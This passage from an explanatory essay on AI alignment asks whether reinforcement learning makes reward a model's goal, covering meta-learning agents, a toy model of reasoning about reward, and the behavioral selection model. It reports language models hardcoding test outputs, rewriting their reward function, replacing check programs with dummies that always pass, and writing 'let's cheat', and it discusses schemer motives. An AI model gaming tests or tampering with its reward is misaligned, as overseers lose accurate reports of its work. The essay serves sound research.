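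| Ordinary room, agent has no notion of a checker | Carries the cup | 1 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Ordinary room, both computations active | Carries the cup | 1 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Loose sticker, both computations active | Moves the sticker | 1 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In the first row, reward strengthens only fetching, however reliable the checker is. In the second, "fetch the cup" and "please the checker" get equal credit because both favored the action the agent took. This refutes the claim that an agent trained on reward must come to want reward.

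The objection leaves open the case in the third row. Reasoning about the checker led the agent to the sticker, which earned a 1, and the update shifted influence from fetching to pleasing the checker. Had the agent carried the cup in that room, it would have earned a 0 and the weights would not have changed. So updates can strengthen a computation that represents the grader because it leads to reward, even though they contain no instruction to want reward. That computation must already exist, at least in a weak form, before an update can strengthen it.

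Real networks don't have two neatly separated computations. Training also changes the layers that produce f and k, so it can build new computations as well as strengthen existing ones. Turner first wrote the 2022 essay as though reward only reinforced existing computations, then revised it some months after publication to allow for new ones.

### Selection and incentives

Ringer makes the same point by comparing reinforcement learning to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit. Ringer thinks this is closer to how reinforcement learning works than the common comparison, in which a dog gets a biscuit each time it sits until it learns that sitting gets biscuits. The analogy is imperfect, since training adjusts one network instead of choosing among a hundred, but it distinguishes a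 process that selects behavior from an incentive that the learner knows about.

With this picture, the CoinRun result is less puzzling, because reward selected for "always go right" as much as for "go to the coin".

Ringer also applies the same reasoning to the familiar worry that models will deceive human graders to get more reward, and divides it into two. First, people may approve of behavior that they would reject if they knew more, and training then makes that behavior more common whether or not the model has any aim. Second, training may produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the reward a person would give, and deception may serve that goal. The second possibility is close to the conclusion of the invariance argument, but it needs an explanation of how the goal arose.

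People can pursue things they never observe, so Ringer goes too far in claiming that, because a model never sees the reward, its learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward". A student who will never learn the result of an exam can still write whatever seems likely to get a high mark, as long as the student has a good idea of how examiners mark.

Selection also gives some support to the view that reward becomes the goal. Whatever the pattern of rewards, training won't select against an agent that correctly predicts which actions earn reward and always takes them. This shows that such an agent would be stable once it existed, but not that training would produce one.

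Whether training finds the best policy depends partly on what the agent happens to try. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to find it eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Suppose an agent would write to the log by accident once in a million episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it never does, in which case R never reinforces that action. Over forty million episodes, it would happen about forty times. A long and varied curriculum makes such accidents more likely if some of the rooms have a log the agent can reach.

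### Three conditions under which reward can become a target

Turner made the original argument about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without modeling what each action will lead to. Most of the replies describe agents with capabilities that the formula doesn't include.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern points out that a simple outer algorithm can produce a sophisticated inner one. If a network is trained by REINFORCE on a changing task and receives its past rewards as input, it can learn to work out what currently earns reward and act on that, even after its weights are frozen. So a trained agent may have a concept of reward even if the algorithm that trained it has none.

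Both sides appeal to evolution. Turner, like Cotra, points out that natural selection left people mostly wanting things other than reproductive success. Gwern notes that natural selection cannot plan, yet it produced people who can, for instance when they try to win at Go. The two points are compatible, since a process that cannot plan can produce planners whose goals differ from what it selected for.

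An agent may also plan with a learned model that includes reward. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion cites the Go program AlphaGo, which simulates future positions and favors moves with high estimated value, based on scoring wins as +1 and losses as −1. Herd, a neuroscientist by background, argues in the same discussion that capable agents will generally choose actions by predicted reward, and will do so more accurately as they get smarter. People don't easily fit this view. They plan, but some sacrifice their lives for others, and many say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would simulate a life of wonderful experiences for them.

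Herd answers that people do maximize predicted reward, but badly. In Herd's account, the thought of a grieving family is so vivid that it outweighs years of predicted pleasure in the machine. This explanation is hard to distinguish from simply caring about the family, and Herd admits to not knowing how to test it.

Finally, the agent may have learned in pretraining that it is being trained and graded. A language model is pretrained on text about reinforcement learning, test suites and human raters, so its k is unlikely to start at zero. This condition matters most for current systems, and it led Turner to withdraw part of the original argument.

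### What Turner has changed

*2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2025) retracts one of Turner's 2022 arguments. The argument was that reward-seeking would have to take root early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that agents would know nothing about reward at that stage, but language models do. Since 2022, Turner has come to see direct pursuit of reward as more likely, partly for this reason and partly because models may have absorbed the idea that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act on it. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

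Turner had also conceded in 2022 that, with a broad curriculum, tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might all strengthen reward-related reasoning. This resembles Redwood Research's point about widely applicable patterns of thought. But the same breadth would also strengthen a general disposition to do what is asked. Which one training strengthens more depends on how well each transfers between tasks and how much reward it adds.

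Turner still defends the claims that reward is not, by definition, the goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimize their reward signal. The third claim is a prediction, and Turner denies that the cheating seen in recent models contradicts it. When a model hardcodes the expected outputs of a program's tests, it scores well in an unintended way, which Turner calls *specification gaming*. Turner reserves *reward optimization* for attempts to raise the signal for its own sake, such as by rewriting the reward function. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a Claude model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

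We can learn little from that count about an agent that pursues reward without tampering. A model's written reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either. Turner acknowledges that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be speaking loosely, imitating text about AIs, pursuing reward as a means, or valuing it for itself.

### Planning and the grading process

The phrase "wants reward" also conflates two properties that Byrnes separates in the comments on *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of when training favors reasoning about reward. The first is whether an agent plans ahead. The second is whether it treats the grading process as a part of the world that it can act on, or behaves as if that process were fixed and out of reach. Byrnes illustrates these properties with a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, using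 deliberately extreme outcomes.

| | Grading process is part of the world | Grading process is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Schemes to seize its reward signal and set it as high as possible | Schemes to force the user into endless exercise |
| Does not plan ahead | Tampers slightly by chance, is reinforced, and tampers more | Pressures the user slightly by chance, is reinforced, and does it more |

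AlphaGo belongs in the upper right cell. It searches hard for a win, but its model includes the Go board and not the computer that records the result. So planning with reward in the model isn't enough to make an agent tamper with the log.

The lower left cell is a problem for anyone who finds the objection reassuring. After a few accidental writes to the log, each followed by a 1, an agent could learn to write to it whenever it can, without representing reward. Nothing in the policy gradient prevents this. Whether such an agent "wants" reward depends on how we define the word. By a purely behavioral standard, a high number in the log could be its goal. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is also behavioral and doesn't require an explicit representation of reward.

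*Physics of RL*, its author replied, takes no position on whether a model conceives of reward as the grader's wishes, whatever updates the model's weights, or a number in memory. It is concerned only with whether the model thinks about the grading process and optimizes for that. This is a broader target than the one Turner denies.

### Where the dispute stands

Few people in these exchanges still defend the argument from definition, though Turner attributes it to Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. A philosophical version of the problem remains open for human minds. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a "puzzle of reward", in which reward has to be simple enough to serve as an innate update signal but also has to be something of basic value that an agent tries to achieve. The proposed solution is to separate these roles, so that reward signals provide evidence about a value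 that the mind represents and pursues. On that view, a 1 from the checker would be evidence that something in the room was worth achieving, but would not itself be the thing worth achieving.

For trained models, the disagreement is now mostly about evidence and how much the distinction matters. One commenter on Turner's 2025 essay accepts that OpenAI's o3 would probably not short-circuit its reward signal, but thinks it does want to "solve the task" in a sense that can include tampering with test code. The commenter considers this goal closer to reward than to human intention and thinks it could become dangerous for similar reasons. Another commenter doubts that the difference matters once a model is in use, when there may be no reward signal to overwrite. A third replies that models may keep learning after release, in which case there would still be a reward signal.

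Turner has said what would show he is wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, given the choice between getting a higher reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without the reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would have to learn this preference through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it, and would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. His second prediction adds the condition that the behavior must not depend on what the model has read about misbehaving AIs.

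*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent measurement of reward-seeking, found that o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with what they believed the grader preferred as reinforcement learning went on. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it as a means, and a model can meet the definition without interfering with the reward signal. The result is evidence that training can strengthen computations about the grader, as in the third row of the table of updates, but it would not settle Turner's prediction either way.

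## Agents that infer the reward function during an episode

The invariance argument is strongest for agents of the kind Gwern described, which receive their past rewards as input while their tasks keep changing. These agents can see the success signal, which means the same thing in every task, and they must use it to do well.

### Training an agent to find out what pays

Suppose the rooms no longer come with a request. Each room has one target object, but the agent isn't told which, and a display shows the checker's output after every delivery. The agent gets ten attempts in each room. If it brings the cup and the display shows 0, then brings the lamp and the display shows 1, it should keep bringing the lamp. In the next room the target is something else. A method for finding the target works in every room, so across many rooms it would earn much more reward than a fixed preference for lamps.

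An agent that has learned such a method is a *meta-learner*. It learns each new task within an episode, without any change to its weights. In this section, an episode is everything the agent does in one task before its memory is cleared, and it may include several attempts.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks this way. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, which serves as its memory. At each step, the network received its observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a flag showing whether the attempt had ended. It kept its memory between attempts at one task and lost it when the task changed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used nearly the same design. The policy has the form

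π(aₜ | x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. The same reward now does two jobs. It still multiplies the weight update during training, as in REINFORCE, but it also tells the network about the task it is in. After training, the researchers froze the weights, which ended the first job and left the second.

Both groups tested their agents on *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent has a limited number of pulls. With five arms and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent earned a total reward of 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 5.0 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same kind of network matched the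 Gittins index after learning to imitate it, so the agent's lower score was probably due to the reinforcement learning and not the network's capacity.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the reward input. Performance was then at chance, even on their easiest bandit problem.

The agent does more than repeat whatever was last rewarded. It can also learn to accept a low reward for the information it provides. In another problem, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5, so 0.2 meant arm 2. The agent had five pulls. It learned to pull the eleventh arm first, although the average reward there was only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten. This strategy yields an average of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 per episode, compared with 11 for trying the ten arms one by one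 until one gives 5 and then staying with it.

### Why the best policy is Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain what this training aims at. Let m be the hidden task, P(m) the share of episodes that use it, and G the total reward in an episode. Training pushes up

J(π) = Σₘ P(m) · E[G | m, π]

This is the weighted average from the rooms, with the curriculum's shares as P(m). The agent doesn't observe m. It has only the history h of what it has seen, done and earned in the episode. By Bayes' rule,

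P(m) · P(h | m) = P(h) · P(m | h)

so among all the training episodes that reach history h, task m makes up a share of P(m | h), the *posterior* probability of m. (The agent's own choices don't distort this, since with the same history it behaves the same way in every task.) To do as well as possible on average, the agent should therefore choose

a*(h) = arg max over a of Σₘ P(m | h) · E[G_h | m, h, a]

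where G_h is the reward still to come if the agent continues with the best policy. In words, the optimal policy maximizes expected return under the posterior over tasks. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the mixture of training episodes already follows it. Nor does anyone have to reward curiosity. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out, maximizing reward over several attempts already makes it worthwhile to explore early.

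In a bandit with two independent arms, each arm's payment probability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If an arm has paid s times in n pulls, the posterior mean of its payment probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). An arm that paid 3 times in 4 has a mean of 4/6, and an untried arm has a mean of 1/2. The table shows the best choice when only one pull is left.

| Payments so far | Mean, arm 1 | Mean, arm 2 | Best last pull |
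|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 paid 3 times in 4, arm 2 untried | 4/6 | 1/2 | Arm 1 |
| Arm 2 paid 3 times in 4, arm 1 untried | 1/2 | 4/6 | Arm 2 |
| Arm 1 paid once in 4, arm 2 untried | 2/6 | 1/2 | Arm 2 |

Between the first two rows, only the arm that pays has changed. The same weights follow the payments to the other arm.

With more pulls left, the arm with the higher mean is not always the better choice. Suppose 100 pulls remain in the first row. An agent that stays with arm 1 can expect about 66.7 more payments. An agent that tries arm 2 for ten pulls, then stays with whichever arm has the higher mean, can expect about 69.1. It can expect slightly fewer payments during those ten pulls, but it sometimes learns that arm 2 pays better and can use it for the other ninety.

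The result describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent this policy and that training finds it. For histories that never occur in training, the network's behavior depends on how it generalizes.

### Comparing the network with the ideal agent

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training reaches the Bayes-optimal policy in practice. They used 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin from its tosses, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

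In the prediction tasks, the researchers gave the network and the ideal agent the same observations and measured how much their predictions differed. In the bandit tasks, they compared the rewards earned, because several policies can be equally good. After training, the network and the ideal agent were almost indistinguishable, and ten separate training runs on each task produced much the same behavior.

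Mikulik and colleagues then compared internal states. For a bandit that pays 0 or 1, the ideal agent only needs to store the number of wins and losses on each arm. They trained a second network to translate the meta-learner's memory into the ideal agent's state, and checked whether the ideal agent would give the same output from the translated state. It nearly always did. Translation in the other direction worked less well. They attribute this to the meta-learner storing more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same estimate of a coin's bias, but the network may store them differently.

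Similar states alone are weak evidence, because even untrained networks often scored well on that measure. An untrained recurrent network tends to end up in a different state for each history, so a translator can recover the counts from the state. The trained network also produces the right outputs, which is stronger evidence.

The surplus memory also matters for premise 2, that training discards what varies. The order of the tosses changes from episode to episode and never helps, but the training objective does not penalize the network for remembering it. Training reliably produced a policy whose behavior did not depend on the order, though its memory could still record it.

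### One goal or a table of responses

Such an agent could be described as having a single constant goal, "obtain whatever this episode rewards". The arm that gives reward changes between episodes, but rewards guide the agent's choices in the same way each time. On this reading, the invariance argument is right about meta-learners, since the agent's lasting orientation is toward reward rather than any particular arm.

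A more modest reading is that training has produced a lookup from evidence to action. For example, with one pull left, the agent makes one choice after three wins and one loss on an arm, and a different choice after one win and three losses. These choices are the best ones for the family of tasks used in training, but they may not be sensible on other tasks. The theory is consistent with both readings, because they describe the same policy on every history that occurs in training.

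Wang and colleagues have some evidence from outside the training set. In one experiment, the agent saw two photographs, one of which was worth +1 and the other −1 for the whole episode, while their positions changed at random. At test the photographs were new and the weights were frozen. From the second choice onward, a successfully trained agent always picked the rewarded photograph, whichever one it had tried first. A list of known photographs could not produce this. But the pattern of evidence was familiar, since one of two pictures always paid and a single result settled which, so a sufficiently abstract lookup would also pass. (Even with the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs reached this level.)

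In another experiment, agents trained on bandits whose two payment probabilities always added up to 1 were tested on bandits with independent arms. They did worse than agents trained on independent arms, possibly because they had learned to ignore one arm when the other paid well. If arm 1 has paid 3 times in 4 and the probabilities must add up to 1, arm 2's expected payment probability is 2/6 instead of 1/2, and there is nothing to gain by trying it. When the arms are independent, an agent that still ignores arm 2 could miss an arm that pays nine times in ten.

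That failure doesn't by itself favor the lookup, because an agent that wanted reward but had a false belief about the arms would make the same mistake. Success on a new family of tasks is more informative, and agents trained on one set of linked probabilities often did well on others.

Two other tests would separate the readings better. One is to change the form of the reward signal. An agent trained on rewards of 0 and 1 could encounter a task where a colored light signals reward instead, with a few early examples in which the light and the number appear together. An agent with a general goal of getting reward, and enough ability to learn what the light means, should start to follow the light. A lookup that takes only the number as input could not respond to it. Wang and colleagues changed the reward probabilities and the photographs, but they always delivered the reward through the same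 input.

The other test is to make the displayed reward conflict with the true one. If the weights are frozen and the display is the agent's only sign of payment, the agent can't detect that the display is false, so following it would be uninformative. To give the agent a second sign, every payment in training could also drop a visible coin into a tray. At test, arm 1 would drop coins while the display shows 0, and arm 2 would drop none while the display shows a payment. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer either sign, so its choice would show which one it had come to rely on. Even then, "whatever this episode rewards" could refer to the number or to the thing the number measures.

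The experiments described here do not include this conflict, because the agent was trained on the same reward it was shown. The sphere-visiting agent comes closest, since it followed its partner despite visible penalties, but it had been able to succeed in training by copying. In the bandit problems there is no one to copy, and an agent that ignores its rewards does no better than chance. Whether an agent learns to use its rewards may therefore depend less on seeing them than on having no easier source of the same information.

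### The Adaptive Agent

The same approach works on a much larger scale. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in a simulated 3D world that allows more than 10⁴⁰ distinct tasks. They drew up a pool of 25 billion tasks, and an automatic curriculum selected those at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

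One test task requires the agent to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Under two hidden rules, bringing one pair of objects together produces the cube, and bringing another pair together destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent tries combinations, sometimes reaches a dead end, and on later attempts goes more directly to the pair that works. Its score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players who had practiced in the same world.

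The Adaptive Agent receives its previous reward at every step, but it also receives a code that states the goal, such as holding a black cube. The training tasks may hide the rules by which objects combine, so the agent has to work out how to reach the goal, but it seldom needs to infer the goal from its rewards. Ortega and colleagues note that reward needs its own input only if the agent's actions and observations don't already determine it. In this case, the goal code and the scene usually determine the reward.

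The Adaptive Agent is thus closer to the original rooms, where the request is visible, than to rooms with a hidden target. Its results fit "do what the goal code describes" and "obtain reward" equally well, because the agent earned reward exactly when it satisfied the coded goal. A simple test to separate the two would be to give the agent a code for the black cube, reward it for holding a yellow pyramid instead, and see which object it pursues on later attempts. Because the code always matched the reward during training, there is little basis for predicting that the agent would switch to the pyramid.

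The agent also had mixed results outside its training conditions. It had never trained with demonstrations, yet it did better after an expert controlled its body for the first attempt. It trained with at most six attempts but kept improving up to 13, then stopped. It failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people could solve it. Such tasks almost never came up in training. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised test scores, especially for the larger network. This fits the earlier evidence that general methods need enough distinct tasks.

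### Language models and visible scores

In most reinforcement learning on language models, as in the path-finding task, the model doesn't see its reward and starts each question with no memory of earlier ones. Such training gives the model no practice in using its scores to infer what the grader rewards.

The Bayesian formula still applies, with the prompt as the only evidence. If prompts contain different clues about the grader, the policy with the highest expected reward uses those clues. A visible score would make the inference more precise, but the agent can begin inferring without one.

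Some tasks provide something close to a visible reward. A coding agent that runs tests, reads which ones failed and tries again has a history much like a bandit player's. If the final reward depends on the same tests, training favors using their results as evidence, which is usually also what the user wants. Meta-learning may even arise when developers don't intend it. Ortega and colleagues show that a learner with finite memory, updated on one endless stream of data, must keep returning to some internal state, and the stretches between returns can then act as separate tasks. They warn that developers cannot easily control what such a learner learns.

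A developer can also put scores in a prompt by listing a model's earlier answers with a number beside each and asking for another answer. If the new answer is better, the model may have inferred what earns a high score, or it may have benefited from rereading its own attempts. Swapping the numbers among the answers would distinguish these explanations. A model that learns from the scores should move toward whichever answers now have high numbers, even bad ones, while a model that relies on its own judgment of the task should change much less.

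## When training on more environments favors reasoning about reward

A language model may learn each kind of task without reasoning about what the grader rewards, even if it could work that out from its prompt. Whether training makes this reasoning common depends on how often the model does it at first, how much it helps, and how quickly the model learns to do the tasks without it. *Physics of RL* puts these quantities into a toy model, which predicts that training on more environments makes reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant. The toy model formalizes a broader account of how training selects motives.

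### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris introduced that account, the *behavioral selection model*, in December 2025. It describes how *cognitive patterns*, which are any computations inside an AI that affect its actions, from a rule of thumb to a long-term goal, gain influence. This happens when the behavior a pattern causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. The same logic applies to Ringer's dogs, except that the patterns compete inside one network.

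A causal graph of what an AI's actions can lead to shows which patterns should do well. For the rooms, a simplified graph is a single chain:

cup on the marked spot → checker outputs 1 → log records 1 → update strengthens the pattern → pattern influences behavior after training → whatever that influence makes possible

A motive is *fit* if the behavior it produces makes training keep it. Redwood Research describes three families of motives that aim at different parts of the chain and can all be about as fit as possible.

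| Motive | What it aims at | Why the agent delivers the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Influence after training, or a close cause of it such as reward | The checker will output 1 |
| Scheming | Something that influence after training makes possible | Training will keep the agent's motives intact for later use |
| Bundle of local drives | Many things near the start of the chain | It likes picking up blue things and putting them on marked spots |

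Fitness alone doesn't determine which of these motives training produces, because all three can lead to the same actions and so earn the same reward. More varied training doesn't necessarily help either. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual way to correct a false goal is to add situations in which pursuing it fails, but a model that correctly anticipates the grader succeeds in those situations too.

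Redwood Research uses the term *implicit priors* for whatever favors one motivation over another when both fit training equally well. Examples include the wider range of environments where a general pattern applies and the extra reasoning that scheming requires. We can't determine from either factor how many environments it takes for a general pattern to overcome the early advantage of habits specific to one environment.

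The behavioral selection model also leaves out some possible sources of motives. An AI might reflect on its motives and change them, and this could matter more than selection during training. If AIs gain better memory and communicate with one another more effectively, motives could also spread between them after release, much as culture shapes what people want. Either process would weaken predictions based only on the training environments.

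### Two ways of doing a task

The toy model in *Physics of RL* sorts a language model's attempts at a task into two groups, depending on whether the model reasons about reward. In a single environment, the expected reward is

J = p·r + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, r is its success rate when it does, and l is its success rate when it doesn't. The essay calls l the *local skill* because it comes from habits that may work only in that environment. The difference r − l is the *skill gap*. The toy model includes reasoning about reward both as an end in itself and as a means to another goal, so it groups fitness-seeking with scheming and compares both with the bundle of local drives.

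All three quantities have to stay between 0 and 1. The toy model therefore gives each an underlying score that can take any value, and converts the score with a sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). If p = σ(z), r = σ(x) and l = σ(y), and training moves each score in proportion to its effect on J, the scores change at these rates:

z: a_z · p(1 − p)(r − l)

x: a_x · p · r(1 − r)

y: a_y · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

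These equations are reconstructed from the essay's definitions and may differ in detail from the essay's own equations. The constants a_z, a_x and a_y are *learnabilities*, which determine how quickly each score responds to training. The factors p and 1 − p in the last two lines represent practice. For example, a model that reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts gets little practice at that reasoning.

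Suppose p = 0.01, r = 0.6 and l = 0.4, and all three learnabilities are 1. The push on the score for p is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002, while the push on the score for local skill is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24. Reasoning about reward helps a lot, but the model does it so rarely that local skill improves first. When local skill reaches 60% and closes the gap, p has risen from 1% to only about 1.003%. Local skill then moves ahead, and p starts to fall.

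Training in a single environment can still favor reasoning about reward if the initial gap is large and local skill improves slowly. It can also do so if there is no gap at first, but the model gets better at using its reasoning about reward so quickly that a gap opens.

One commenter on the essay considers this second route an addition to the behavioral selection model. An agent that thinks explicitly about reward might try more effective strategies and apply what it learns elsewhere, even if the reasoning is unhelpful at first. But the commenter also thinks it quite plausible that local drives would instead make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

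### Adding environments

More environments matter because of *transfer*, the effect that learning in one environment has on behavior in another. Suppose there are N similar environments, and learning in any one of them has c times as much effect in each of the others as it has in its own. Each learnability is then effectively

a · [1 + (N − 1)c]

The other environments make no difference when c = 0, and learning is N times as fast when c = 1. The toy model allows different values of c for the habit of reasoning about reward, the skill of using that reasoning, and local skill.

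In the example, training on 200 environments raises the push on p's score from 0.002 to about 0.4 if the habit transfers fully. If local skill doesn't transfer, the push on it stays at 0.24 in each environment. The habit then has the stronger push but starts much further behind, so the initial pushes alone don't determine which will win. The table continues the example, assuming local skill doesn't transfer.

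| Environments | What transfers fully | Initial push on p's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.002 | p stays near 1% until local skill catches up |
| 200 | The habit of reasoning about reward | 0.4 | p reaches about 3%, then local skill overtakes |
| 200 | The habit and the skill of using it | 0.4 | p rises toward 100% before local skill catches up |

In the last row, practice in each environment makes reasoning about reward more useful in all the others, so the gap widens as this reasoning becomes more common.

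If the habit, the skill of using it and local skill all transferred equally well, extra environments would speed up all three by the same factor and leave the outcome unchanged. So in this simple version, training on more environments favors reasoning about reward only because that reasoning transfers better than the alternative.

The *critical diversity* is the smallest number of environments at which training favors reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* calculates it for a case with an initial skill gap, where reasoning about reward transfers well and local skill hardly transfers. The critical diversity rises as the initial value of p falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

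The version of the example in which only the habit transfers shows where such a line can come from. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about N(r − l). Added up over the time it takes local skill to catch up, the skill gap comes to about 0.33. For the habit to take over in time, 0.33 × N has to be at least about as large as the initial 1/p, so N must be about 3/p:

| Starting p | Approximate critical diversity |
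|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

The habit grows faster as p rises, because the model has more rewarded examples of it to learn from. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar effect as "rich-get-richer dynamics".

*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ in starting success rate, how quickly the model learns, and how similar they are to one another. Skills transfer more between similar environments. Reasoning about reward again became more common as the number of environments grew, as long as it helped on average and transferred no worse than local skill. Three ways of arranging the environments gave lines with similar slopes. The threshold number of environments means little in these simulations, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the calculations manageable.

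### Assumptions and objections

The essay's author calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic:

- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't.
- A single number represents the tendency to reason about reward in each environment.
- The effects of transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Getting better without reasoning about reward doesn't make the model any better when it does reason about reward, or the reverse.

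The toy model also trains on all environments at once. The author tried a curriculum of increasing difficulty instead and reports that the main conclusions seemed to stay the same.

Sorting attempts into two groups is hard in practice. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at great length about what its environments were really testing, with layers of guesses about what "they" wanted it to think. The paper found that this reasoning could support nearly any interpretation of the model's motives. A researcher measuring p would therefore have to decide whether to count any passing thought about tests or only thoughts that change the answer.

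The assumption that the two skills are separate probably matters more. In the rooms, knowing that the checker looks for a sticker does little for an agent that can't carry a cup. If reasoning about reward builds on local skill, r rises as l does, and the gap may never close. The essay's author instead expects this dependence to make reasoning about reward easier to learn.

One commenter objects that the toy model ignores the capacity that reasoning about reward takes up. If this reasoning adds only a little to local skill, an agent with limited capacity might do better to improve the local skill further. The commenter also notes that limited capacity can favor reasoning about reward when it generalizes very well, since one general skill may take up less capacity than hundreds of local ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the local skill the general one can replace. Knowing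 what a hidden test checks can't replace knowing how to program, so reasoning about reward may save little capacity in coding tasks.

### Other skills that transfer

A more basic objection is that the equations contain nothing specific to reward. The same commenter points out that arithmetic also generalizes across environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Another adds that the same is probably true of most abstract reasoning skills that developers want. The essay's author notes that much of the analysis would also apply to other patterns that help in enough of the training, such as power-seeking.

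p could instead be the chance that the model carefully works out what the request asks for. Suppose it does this in 30% of attempts at the start, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The push on this habit in one environment is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, about 21 times the push on reasoning about reward in the earlier example. If the habit transfers as well as reasoning about reward does, training on more environments will spread the habit sooner.

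Once the model usually works out the request, reasoning about reward has to outperform that approach, which is harder to beat than a collection of local habits. In the loose-sticker example, aiming at the checker's output succeeded in only two more rooms out of 100 than fetching did, so the gap is 0.02 instead of 0.2. With p still at 1%, the push from 200 environments with full transfer is about 0.04 instead of 0.4.

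That gap may be small, but it can persist. In the toy model, a language model can eventually reach perfect success with or without reasoning about reward, so the advantage of such reasoning is temporary, and the habit has to spread before the advantage disappears. With faulty graders, an agent that only does what people ask can never earn full reward. If its success rate levels off at 95% while aiming to satisfy the checker achieves 97%, p will keep rising as long as training continues, even in a single environment. With 200 environments and full transfer, p would rise 200 times as fast.

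The effect of training on more environments therefore depends on the graders. If they accurately reward the intended task, a general habit of following requests can come to score as well as reasoning about reward, and that habit probably starts out much more common. If similar faults recur across the graders, reasoning about those faults has a lasting advantage that also transfers. The transfer argument favors reward over obedience only if there is such an advantage or the alternatives start very slowly.

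### Evidence from training

No published experiment appears to have measured critical diversity directly. *Physics of RL* says existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult to analyze, and proposes small, purpose-built experiments instead. Researchers would first train a language model to reason about reward at a chosen rate, using environments where such reasoning is known to help. They would then run reinforcement learning on different numbers of environments, to see whether the habit can start out rarer and still take over when there are more of them. Training on each environment separately would show how much the habit and the skills transfer between environments.

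The closest experiment so far gives mixed support to the idea that reasoning about reward transfers well. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available language models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders, without telling the models about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

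One set of tasks came close to testing the invariance argument. Yudelson and Ivanov varied how the tests worked so that no single exploit would succeed on every task. The one thing the tests had in common was that each was a command that returned the code 0 if and only if the solution passed. Both models found a way to exploit this, replacing standard programs, such as the one that runs commands, with dummies that always returned 0. This did not become their main way of cheating, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training.

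The trained models also cheated more often than the originals in unfamiliar environments, including a game against a strong chess program. In a task that timed calculations, one model did them before the timer started. But in a maze task, the models usually didn't search the computer's files for the reward function, although they could have. On the few occasions when they did, they exploited it. In other tasks, they tried only the first exploit they came up with.

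Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of exploits, with only a slight drive to use them, instead of a general desire for reward. Such a desire should have produced fairly even gains wherever there was reward to exploit, but in the toy model's terms, transfer was strong between similar environments and weak elsewhere. If c for the habit were 0.1 instead of 1, 200 environments would multiply the push on p by about 21 instead of 200. In the original example, the push would reach only 0.04, well below the 0.24 for local skill.

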